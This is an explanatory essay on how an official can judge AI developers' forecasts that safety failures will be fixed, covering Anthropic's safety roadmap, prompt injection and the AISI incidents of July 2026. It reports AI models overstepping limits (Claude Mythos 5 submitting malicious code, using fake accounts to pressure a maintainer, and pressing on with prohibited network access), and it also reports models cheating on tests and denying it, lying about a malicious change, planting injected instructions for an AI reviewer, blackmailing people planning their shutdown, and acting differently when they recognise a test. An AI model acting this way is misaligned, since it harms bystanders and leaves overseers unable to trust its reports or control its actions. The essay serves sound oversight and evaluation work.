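| Study work under extreme security, phase 1 | None given | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then broadly achieved |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | None given | July 1, 2026 | Achieved |
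| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | None given | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |
| Check training data and assess models' alignment | High for some parts, moderate for others | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired October 19 |
| Match or beat outside attackers with internal red-teaming | Moderate | January 1, 2027 | Achieved October 6, 2026 |

Anthropic announced on July 8 that it had met the policy goal, a week after the target date, but its Advanced AI Framework, the document that met the goal, is dated June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). If a one-day delay in reporting the first goal doesn't count, the company met five of its seven goals by the first date it set for each. One was four and a half months late, and the company retired the other without fully completing it.

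Anthropic's record is much better than that of the clinical trial leaders, few of whom finished on time. Most of its goals were short tasks that its own staff could carry out, whereas a trial depends on finding enough patients. Anthropic also set nearly all the target dates less than eight months ahead. The record is therefore good evidence that the company can estimate how long such tasks will take.

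Anthropic met both of the goals in which it had high confidence throughout. Of the two in which it had moderate confidence in at least some parts, it met one early and only partly met the other. This pattern is encouraging, but it is not enough to judge the company's calibration. "Moderate confidence" could mean 50% or 75%, and nobody can score the forecasts without knowing which. Anthropic already writes down its confidence, so it could easily add a number.

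Five goals were still open in October, including the automated attack investigations and central records due on January 1, 2027. Anthropic also planned to publish a policy proposal on outside evaluators by December 15, 2026. By January 15, it intended to publish a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it had decided against one. The largest goal, completing a strong majority of a long list of security improvements, is due on July 1, 2027.

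### From finished tasks to solved problems

Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways past them. Its red-teaming goal was to have an internal method that could do at least as well as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic tested its automated system on eight questions and three generations of filters, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

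Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would solve this research problem, and it did so almost three months early. But the result was a better way of finding holes in the filters, and finding them quickly is also evidence that they exist. How much safer the filters become depends on how well the company repairs them. Anthropic's larger aim was to stay ahead of attackers backed by governments, but the test compared its system only with people who had responded to a public offer of rewards.

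Red-teaming a filter also cannot reveal that someone has left it switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had not been running on conversations with contractors who help train its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the company thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But Anthropic concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist, and it raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". The official could not have learned of this gap from a list of completed tasks, because none of the tasks was to check whether the filters covered every use of the models.

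The alignment goal is harder to interpret. Anthropic kept its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, public and up to date. It also included evidence from interpretability in all its recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. It reviewed a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the constitution, as planned, but stopped doing so routinely after finding nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It also deliberately built misaligned models to test its arguments about alignment, but did this less extensively than it had intended.

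Stopping a check that finds nothing may be sensible, but the review was designed to find only conflicts that Claude could detect, so a clean result is weak evidence about subtler ones. Anthropic also had a long-term goal that serious violations of the constitution in real use would be rare or would require someone to deliberately break through the model's protections. This was the claim about the problem itself, but it too covered only violations that Claude could detect, and it had no date. Only the tasks, meaning the checks and assessments, had dates.

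In May 2026 Anthropic listed an alignment goal with a target date. It has since replaced that goal with a minimum promise to keep its public constitution current while it reconsiders which goals are most useful. It first promised to update the public document within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it changed the terms so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new version, which may be later than the internal update. Anthropic described this as a clarification and published both versions.

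In February, Anthropic believed its alignment assessments and monitoring were good enough to show that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models was very low. According to a summary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's rating for one of the main risks, misalignment in high-stakes settings, rose from "very low" to "low" between its two reports. The rating might have been even higher without the company's safety work, so the rise doesn't show that the work failed. But a developer can finish its safety tasks on schedule and still see the risk rise if its models become more dangerous in the meantime.

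The roadmap was also meant to cover only what Anthropic plans to do by itself, not everything that safety requires. Anthropic makes recommendations for the whole industry too, but it does not promise to follow them unconditionally on its own. The roadmap is therefore least likely to set target dates for the measures that a single company is least able to take, which may include some of the most important ones.

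In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the roadmap with some good details but makes a stronger criticism, arguing that nobody knows of any route to solving alignment, even a long and laborious one. Mowshowitz expects all of Anthropic's plans to fail "when it counts" unless training models on the constitution basically works by itself. If that is right, Anthropic could complete every task on the roadmap without solving alignment. Leike, who thinks alignment looks increasingly solvable, would presumably give the same tasks more credit.

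Their disagreement suggests that the official can ask any developer whether the problem would be solved if the engineers finished everything on their list. For some problems, the engineers can say yes and explain why, which makes the developer's record of finishing tasks on time directly relevant. For example, if agents get around restrictions because of six known faults in the software that confines them, repairing those faults should help a great deal. If the engineers can say only that the tasks are useful steps, their punctuality shows that they are well organised, but the official still has to estimate how far away the solution is.

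### Interpretability by 2027

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that the company aimed to have interpretability methods that could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Unlike most of the goals in the roadmap, this one describes a result that a safety plan could use. If researchers could find most of a model's problems by examining its inner workings, they would depend less on behavioral tests, in which the model might act unusually well.

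In the 2023 interview, Leike told Filan about an OpenAI project in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron, the smallest computing unit, in the much older model GPT-2. He said the explanations generally weren't very good, partly because one neuron often represents many different concepts. He suspected that finding a better unit to study might be much harder than applying the method to a whole model.

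Interpretability is now a regular part of Anthropic's safety work. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to use interpretability to learn things that behavioural tests alone would miss, and was moderately confident of succeeding. By October, it described interpretability methods as an important part of how it assesses alignment. This is clear progress, but Anthropic has not announced that these methods can reliably detect most problems, which is a much higher standard than contributing useful evidence.

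The deadline is ambiguous in the same way as Suleyman's forecast about hallucination. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year, which is less than a month away, or the end, which is more than a year away. The word "most" is a bigger difficulty, because calculating the share of problems that a method detects requires knowing how many problems there are, and nobody knows that for a real model.

Researchers can measure how reliably they detect faults in models by planting the faults themselves. For example, one team could train twenty models, each with a different hidden fault, and another team could try to find the faults without knowing what they are. If it finds eighteen, the detection rate is 90% for faults of that kind. Natural faults may be harder to find, so the figure would probably be too high for them, but it would be much better than having no figure. OpenAI included a similar test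 in its plan for Superalignment, and Anthropic's experiments with deliberately misaligned models could serve the same purpose. To make its forecast checkable, Anthropic would have to announce before the test how many faults it expects to find.

### A small and selected record

Ideally, the official's reference class would consist of developers' forecasts that they would solve a serious safety problem by a date that has now passed. Very few of the cases described so far fit. The forecasts made in 2023 about hallucination do, but whether they came true depends on the definition used. The deadlines for Superalignment and Amodei's interpretability goal have not passed, or not clearly. The research intern forecast was about a capability, and most of the roadmap goals were tasks rather than solutions to safety problems.

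Seven goals are very few, even as a record of tasks. They are also not a random sample of Anthropic's safety goals, because Anthropic chose them, set the dates and decided whether it had met them, and the same staff worked on several of them in the same eight months. Even if the sample were random, the company's true rate of meeting its first date could be anywhere from about 36% to 92% (a standard 95% range). Anthropic also removes some details from the public version of the roadmap to protect its security and intellectual property.

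A bigger distortion comes from the developers and forecasts missing from the record. A company that publishes no target dates cannot miss any, so a simple list of failures would make the most secretive developers look the most reliable. Anthropic's late security phase and unfinished alignment work are public because the company reported them. If officials preferred a silent competitor because of those admissions, developers would have a reason to stop reporting, and officials would soon have fewer records to examine.

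The official can collect a more useful sample from the developer that made the forecast. Over the past two years, it has probably promised its customers many fixes in support messages, contracts and release notes. The official can ask for all of these promises, with their original dates and wording, including those the developer later postponed or dropped. Other customers can help check whether the list is complete. Most of the promises will concern smaller faults than agents that work around their restrictions, so the official should separate promises to fix faults whose cause the developer already understood at the time from promises to fix faults whose cause it still had to find.

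## Judging whether a safety failure is temporary

The official's list of old promises helps to show how reliable the developer is. It doesn't show whether this particular failure, agents working around their restrictions, is the kind that goes away. Some failures disappear within a model generation or two. Others shrink without ever quite vanishing, or come back in a new form. Five questions help to tell them apart:

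1. Do the engineers know the cause?
2. Has the failure shrunk from one generation of models to the next?
3. Is anyone trying to defeat the fix?
4. Does the fix work in settings the engineers did not prepare for?
5. Will the measure still be trustworthy when models are more capable?

Engineers know what causes a failure when they can make it appear and disappear. Suppose the agency's agents get around a restriction only after a task has timed out. The engineers can force a time-out, watch the failure happen, change the software and watch it stop. If they can only describe the failure, for example by calling the agents overeager, they still have to find the cause, and nobody can predict when they will.

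A failure rate that falls from one model to the next is good news if someone ran the same test on both. The reason for a low rate also matters. An agent may respect a restriction because its training worked or because it lacks the skill to get around it. In the second case, the failure rate will rise as models become more capable.

A fix that deals with accidents may do little against people who study it to find a way around it. It may also work only in the situations the engineers had in mind. For example, agents that have learned to leave benefit records alone may still tamper with a payment system.

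Whether the measure can be trusted matters most, because the official relies on tests to learn about trends and new settings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that an alignment test has to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, which is much harder than establishing what it can do. If a more capable model recognises the test and behaves better during it, the measured failure rate can fall while the real rate stays the same.

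### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that hides hostile instructions in material a model reads. Someone claiming benefits might upload a letter that includes the instruction "approve this claim" in tiny white type. A clerk would not notice the line, but an AI agent reads all the text in the file and may follow the instruction.

Engineers understand the cause of prompt injection well. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and nothing in its design reliably separates what it should obey from what it should only read. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre contrasted this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that asks for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the program's own command and the form entry to the database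 separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command. The centre saw no equivalent for language models. It warned that prompt injection might never be fully eliminated, and advised designers to limit the damage a successful attack could do. The same month, OpenAI compared prompt injection with online scams and thought a complete solution unlikely.

Knowing the cause is not always enough. An agent has to act on some of what it reads, such as the directions printed on a form, so engineers cannot remove the cause without making the agent much less useful.

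Developers can still make attacks succeed less often. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model at least matched Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it adds to its products, so customers may have better protection than the results suggest. But the company also found the new model more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

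Attackers also get more than one try. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer cuts the rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. A tenfold improvement would cut accidental failures to a tenth, but a determined attacker could offset it by trying ten times as often, and uploading another letter takes almost no effort. Real attackers do better than these figures because they learn from failed attempts.

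AI models can also be the attackers. In the AISI tests of July 2026 described below, Claude Mythos 5 tried prompt injection without anyone asking it to. Anthropic examined eight of its runs. In five of them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model expected another AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions that would sway the review.

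A developer who forecasts that prompt injection will be gone in two years is therefore predicting something that neither OpenAI nor the UK's cybersecurity agency expected to happen at all. A forecast that a named set of attacks will succeed a tenth as often is much easier to believe. "Never fully solved" is also a weak claim, since it would be true even if only one attack in a billion worked. People still fall for scams, and banks limit the damage by delaying large transfers and capping losses. How much the official should worry depends mostly on what an agent could do after obeying the hidden line. If a person still has to approve each claim, a successful attack may achieve very little.

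### Leike's optimism and Hubinger's doubts

Agents can also misbehave when nobody is attacking them. In early 2025 this seemed to be getting worse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on checks of whether its code worked, OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in tests, and most leading models were willing to blackmail people who planned to shut them down. Leike wrote the worried memo that "didn't age well" in response to results like these.

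In January 2026, Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that one tested form of misbehaviour, agentic misalignment, had fallen to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. Agentic misalignment is when an agent chooses to do harm in pursuit of a goal, as in the blackmail tests. Leike's main lesson was that simple changes to training work very well.

Other researchers became more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and that David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn each time. Models improve gradually, so no single one is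 likely to gain a decisive advantage before anyone can correct it. If that is right, most safety failures should be temporary, because people will survive and study them.

Hubinger, posting as evhub, accepts much of this. If alignment only meant training away easily detected misbehaviour, Hubinger would not expect developers to fail. But all the misaligned behaviour so far has been easy to detect, because either the models' written reasoning showed bad intentions or researchers could devise a scenario that brought the behaviour out. Two harder problems have barely begun to appear.

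One problem is supervising systems smarter than their supervisors. Once people can no longer follow a model's work, they have no reliable answer to train it towards.

The other comes from training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. These tasks reward gathering money and influence. They may also produce a model with lasting goals of its own, which would then have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes those goals. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%, and nearly two years later still considered it the most worrying possibility, because developers had done so little training of this type. Hubinger did lower a similar estimate, for catastrophe from text prediction, the first stage of training, from 5–10% to 1–5% as larger models arrived without the problem.

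Leike and Hubinger agree about most of the facts, including that nobody has solved the problem of supervising superhuman systems. They disagree about how much success in fixing visible failures should reassure anyone about hidden ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that basic methods for supervising smarter systems had worked better than expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people.

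Clerks at the official's agency can read a benefit decision and see whether an agent broke a rule, so for now the agency's problem is a kind that developers have had some success in fixing. Hubinger's argument counts more against a forecast about the agents of 2032, or a forecast that misbehaviour in general will end.

### The incidents of July 2026

About six months after Leike's post, agents misbehaved in ways anyone could recognise. In July 2026, AISI reported that all five leading models it had checked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Later that month, AISI found something worse in another set of tests.

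AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. AISI had told Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called this an honest mistake, pretended to correct it and tried again. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

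The instructions for some of the tasks mistakenly prohibited the network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to use it anyway in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. This is especially relevant to the agency because its rules will sometimes make a task impossible by accident too, and the official needs agents that stop and ask when that happens.

In AISI's full study of the case, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the worst episode in simulation. They took the agent's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 statements, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the agent continue. With all 16 statements added, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to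 attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Yet when the researchers stopped and asked Mythos 5, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they gave that answer, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The gap between answers and actions was smaller for some models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 may have behaved this way because its alignment training worked for answering questions but carried over poorly to long, difficult tasks. An official who tested such an agent by interviewing it would have been reassured.

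The cause is only partly known. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company had described both problems in earlier system cards. Järviniemi and colleagues found good evidence of the motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be fictional because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. The researchers catalogued 15 clearly invalid arguments of this sort, all favouring the conclusion that let the agent continue. They suspect that training rewarded convenient reasoning when it helped a model complete its tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

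### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
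| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rate for Claude models rose steeply from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero in newer ones, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose with each model. Part of this table therefore fits the claim that AI agents are getting safer, and part fits the claim that they are getting more dangerous. The official needs the trend for the particular developer and the particular failure, and even that trend can reverse with one release.

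GPT-5.5's 0% shows why the reason for a low rate matters. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, and its more capable successors overcame more of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 also mostly cited practical obstacles. When Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 held back, it was mostly on the grounds that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is a better sign for the future.

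The 32% for GPT-6 Astra may overstate the rate outside tests. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly identified its tool results as fabricated, and it might have been more careful with a real target. But the attacks still went beyond its instructions, and Mythos 5 had treated a real person as fictional, so an agent's belief that nothing is real offers little protection.

The zeros may understate the problem. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the fall, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the newer Claude models' reasoning. Both explanations may be partly right, and these tests cannot separate them.

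Models' awareness of being tested has kept growing. Anthropic examined the inner workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during alignment audits and found signs in 43% of the records that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, credits the company with reporting these numbers but complains that it gives little idea of how much the awareness changes what the model does, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that a model's tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Kahn also reports Pachocki's warning that models are becoming harder to monitor.

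Even a perfect score would fall far short of answering the official's question. AISI ran Opus 5.5 through 300 simulations and saw no attacks. By the arithmetic used earlier for the agency's evaluator, that result supports confidence only that the rate in such simulations is below about 1%, while the agency's criterion was 1 in 10,000.

The setting makes an even larger difference. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of activity by the company's models, 9.2 million of which showed possible signs of internet access. The search found four incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems, and no others as serious. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. A narrower search had missed one of them, so the count may be incomplete. Still,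 four in 9.2 million is a tiny fraction, while 9 in 43 is about a fifth. Agents with a hard hacking task, live internet access and no permitted way forward behave very differently from agents doing ordinary work. Neither figure can replace a test on benefit claims.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 cites these incidents as the reason for the company's higher rating of misalignment risk. The incidents also support part of Leike's case. Mythos 5 went into use in June 2026, and Mythos 5.1, which attacked in 0.3% of the simulated runs, came out on September 1. If better training explains most of the drop in attacks, Anthropic largely fixed a serious failure in about three months.

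A developer can be right about every such fix and still leave the agency with a lasting problem. Suppose a new model arrives every six months, and each one brings a new kind of workaround that takes three months to find and remove. Every failure is temporary, but the agents misbehave half the time. The official should therefore ask for a forecast about workarounds of any kind, including those nobody has seen yet, though the developer will probably be less confident about that forecast.

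### Blackmail in tests

The blackmail tests provide the best example of a failure that a developer fixed. Anthropic wrote training examples aimed at agentic misalignment, added suitable tasks to the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and created artificial data for the system that assigns those rewards. The blackmail rate fell to almost zero in the next model and was still that low several months later, when Leike wrote *Alignment is not solved*. This is the developer's own account of test results, so it does not prove that no Claude model will ever threaten anyone.

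Several things made blackmail easier to fix than prompt injection or the attacks of July 2026. Researchers could produce it at will by writing a scenario, and could recognise it immediately in the model's output. They could then change the training and run the same scenarios again. Nobody outside the company was working to bring the behaviour back. Anthropic also didn't need to fully understand why models resorted to blackmail, because it had found something that reliably stopped the behaviour.

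Anthropic also had some evidence that its models were not behaving well only because they noticed they were being tested. While preparing Claude Opus 4.5, it found and removed a set of training data that made the model much more likely to notice tests. The finished model was much less aware of tests and also much less misaligned, whereas it should have behaved worse if the good results had come mainly from noticing tests. Other parts of the training may have changed too, so this was not a clean experiment, but Leike concluded that test awareness had played only a minor part in the improvement.

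In AISI's simulations, newer Claude models made fewer attacks but showed more awareness of tests, so nobody can yet say how much of the improvement is real. The official can ask the developer to repeat the Opus 4.5 check on the agency's agents by making them less likely to recognise a test and then counting the workarounds again. If the count stays low, the claim that the failure is temporary deserves much more weight.

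## Allowing for the forecaster's interests and inside knowledge

Most of what the official knows about the agents comes from the developer, which wants to keep the agency as a customer. Its forecast of a fix by December 2028 could be too early for four reasons. The engineers may have made an honest mistake. The company may privately expect a later date, which would make the forecast a strategic misrepresentation, a forecast deliberately made more favourable than the forecaster's real belief to gain approval or money. The engineers may have chosen this work because they were unusually hopeful about it. Or the official may have heard only this forecast because nobody repeated the gloomier ones.

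The official needs a different correction for each reason a forecast may be too hopeful. Past overruns are a good guide to how much to correct for sincere optimism. They work less well against misrepresentation, because a company that expects the official to add 50% to its estimate can first cut the estimate by a third. The official then has to check the evidence independently or penalize false forecasts. If the team is made up of optimists, asking more of its members won't help, so the official should ask people who understand the work but didn't choose to join it. If hopeful forecasts are simply repeated more widely, the official should put the same question to everyone and count all the answers.

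### Error or lie

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, tried to separate honest error from lying. They compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates that decision makers had when they chose to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects and were 28% higher on average across all 258, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, arguing that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and that the profession would have learned from them over that time.

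They also drew on interviews by another researcher, Martin Wachs, in which American transit planners said they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. These interviews are more direct evidence of lying than any overrun, though they cover a small number of projects.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledged that they had no final proof, and their statistical argument has a gap because the planning fallacy also pushes errors in one direction. The psychology students kept making the mistake even though they remembered missing earlier deadlines. Choosing between honest estimates can produce the same pattern, because planners tend to pick the options with underestimated costs, which look cheapest. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) call this the "winner's curse" in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*.

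The official could make this mistake too. Suppose five developers would each need 30 months to fix the problem, and each estimates the time with a typical error of six months in either direction. If the official picks the developer with the earliest date, that date will on average be about 23 months away, which is seven months too early, even though all five estimates were honest and they were right on average.

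Comparing projects with different incentives is a better way to detect misrepresentation. Rail projects in the 2002 study exceeded their cost estimates by 45% on average, and roads by 20%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that promoters of rail lines, bridges and tunnels more often have to win a vote, while American states receive most of their highway money by formula and so gain less from a low estimate. Roads are also simpler to build, so the difference in overruns doesn't prove misrepresentation.

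The official's simplest check is to ask which date the company has given its own board and staff. If that date is 2030, the company has told the official something it doesn't believe. If it is also 2028, the forecast is probably sincere, and the official can go back to using past overruns to correct it.

### Who joins the field and who gets quoted

People who expect a technology to succeed are more likely to make a career of it. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, looked for this effect in old predictions of human-level AI. The median forecast from researchers working on AGI was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. AI Impacts concluded that expert forecasts were probably too early, perhaps by decades, but conceded that the AGI researchers might simply have known more.

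That concession now looks important, because the wider field has moved towards the people whom AI Impacts suspected of optimism. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047, and that the dates from other forecasting methods also moved earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which reports the survey, questioned 2,778 researchers and checked whether those who took part differed from those who did not. Asking such a wide group reduces selection bias, but it also brings in many people who know less about the newest systems.

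These forecasts are about capabilities. When a company forecasts that problems will be solved, who chooses to work there could bias the forecast in either direction. A researcher who thinks the company's approach to alignment is hopeless is less likely to take a job there, or to stay. But many people go into AI safety because they think the problem is unusually hard. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the official should consult people outside the company rather than adjust the forecast by a fixed number of years.

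Selection also affects which forecasts people hear. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates get more publicity. People like to say surprising things, and someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect human-level AI by then will mention it, and the others may not. A reader who collected the predictions would find only early ones. AI Impacts very roughly estimated that public statements gave dates less than a decade earlier than surveys did.

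The same thing can happen inside a developer's company. Suppose forty engineers estimate when the workarounds will stop, and their answers range from one year to ten. The sales team quotes only the engineer who said two years. That engineer may be sincere and well informed, but the official also needs to see the other 39 answers.

### Bets on deadlines at Google

Companies rarely publish what their staff privately expect, but Google let two economists study some of these expectations. From 2005 to 2007, its employees could bet play money on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals and exchange their winnings for raffle tickets. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) treated the market price of each outcome as an estimate of its probability and compared those prices with the results.

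The markets were too optimistic mainly about whether projects would finish on schedule, with no clear optimism about product quality or demand. People working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success. Experienced programmers at headquarters were less optimistic and made better returns, and their bets moved prices back towards realistic levels. The optimism had essentially disappeared by the end of the period.

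Some project members may have been trying to impress their managers, but there was also evidence of sincere optimism. When Google's share price rose 2%, the price of good outcomes rose by three to four percentage points, and the effect faded within days. A higher share price shouldn't make software easier to finish, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the effect to mood. New employees were also more optimistic than others, perhaps because they mistook targets for forecasts. Google officially advised its staff to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time.

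The official could therefore ask the developer for estimates from experienced engineers who work on other products. These engineers understand how the company builds things, and nobody will judge them by whether this fix arrives on time.

### Pessimism that pays

Forecasters with a stake in the outcome are sometimes pessimistic. When a government proposes a safety or pollution rule, the companies that would have to obey it gain if people believe compliance will be slow and expensive. *Innovation and Regulation in the Automobile Sector* (Hwang and Peak, 2006) compared such forecasts with what happened later.

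| Requirement | Regulator's estimate | Industry's estimate | Later estimate or price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California "low emission" car, per car | $199 | $1,689 | $168 |
| California "ultra low emission" car, per car | $312 | $2,799 | $336 |
| US reformulated gasoline, phase 1, per gallon | 3.1–5.1¢ | 8.2–14.0¢ | 2.2¢ |
| US low-sulphur highway diesel, per gallon | 1.9–2.4¢ | 3.3¢ | 2.2¢ |

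Carmakers estimated that the first requirement would cost ten times the later figure, while the regulator's estimate was 18% too high. Even the industry's own consultants thought the carmakers' estimate was too high, and put the cost for California at $1,019. Hwang and Peak found that, across the rules they reviewed, industry typically overestimated costs by a factor of 2 to 10, and regulators by a factor of 1 to 2.

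Hwang worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigns for stricter rules, and the later figures for California started from the regulator's own analysis. The two fuel comparisons come from *Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs* (Anderson and Sherwood, 2002), a study by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of its own accuracy. It found that all the advance estimates tended to be too high and that the EPA's were closest. *EPA Underestimated Emissions Control Costs for Model Year 2004-2010 Heavy-Duty Trucks*, by NADA, a trade association of vehicle dealers, found the opposite for truck rules, with actual costs two to five times the EPA's estimates. The dealers were arguing against new fuel economy rules at the time. Interests can therefore affect the scoring of old forecasts as well as the forecasts themselves.

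Studies by people with less at stake find smaller errors. Harrington and colleagues compared regulators' estimates with later costs for 25 rules, mostly American, and found that 12 estimates were too high and 6 too low. They also describe a 1980 study which found that the EPA usually overestimated the capital costs of pollution control and that industry overestimated them somewhat more. Morgenstern (2017), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 further comparisons and found only a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

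Some of the overestimation was honest, because nobody foresaw the inventions that made compliance cheaper. In the 1970s, for example, Honda met American pollution limits by redesigning the engine, when most experts thought cars would need catalytic converters. But these inventions should have surprised regulators as much as companies, so unforeseen invention can't easily explain why industry's estimates were usually higher than regulators'. Excessive caution could explain part of the difference, and companies' self-interest probably explains some of the rest.

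The direction of the error also depends on who wants the project. According to The American Prospect, a Firestone executive said a strict limit on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, would lead to "economic disaster". The rule cost about $20 million a year. The same article reports that cost estimates for cleaning up polluted sites have been too low. Cleanups are public projects that both the agency and its contractors want approved. Harrington and colleagues make a similar distinction.

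AI developers make both kinds of forecast. A developer may say that its agents will stop working around their restrictions in two years, and that it would need four years to start keeping the complete activity logs the official has asked for. The first forecast helps it sell the agents and the second helps it avoid work, so the official should suspect that the fix will take longer than two years and the logs less than four. Anthropic's statement that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action could be correct, but it came from a company that would have had to build them alone. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992) observed that carmakers were more likely to object to rules on technical grounds than on cost, because they didn't want to appear to oppose safety. A claim that something is technically impossible therefore needs the same check as a claim that it costs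 too much.

The developer's critics have interests too. A company that sells monitoring services gains if the official believes the problem will last, and so does a researcher whose grant depends on it.

### The case for trusting insiders

An official who discounted every forecast from someone with a stake in the outcome would lose a lot of information. Developers see experimental results, including failures that are never published, months before anyone else, and they know which methods they haven't tried yet. Harrington and colleagues say that regulated companies, similarly, generally know more than the regulator about the possible ways to comply. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, company leaders have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent AI progress, even though they were too optimistic.

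Developers can also make their own forecasts come true. Google tried for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project and failed each time. After a senior manager told the whole company that the betting on this goal had been very pessimistic, Google changed its plans for the team and the type of candidate it wanted, and filled the post that quarter. An outsider who predicted a seventh failure from the first six would have been wrong, because the people in charge had changed their approach.

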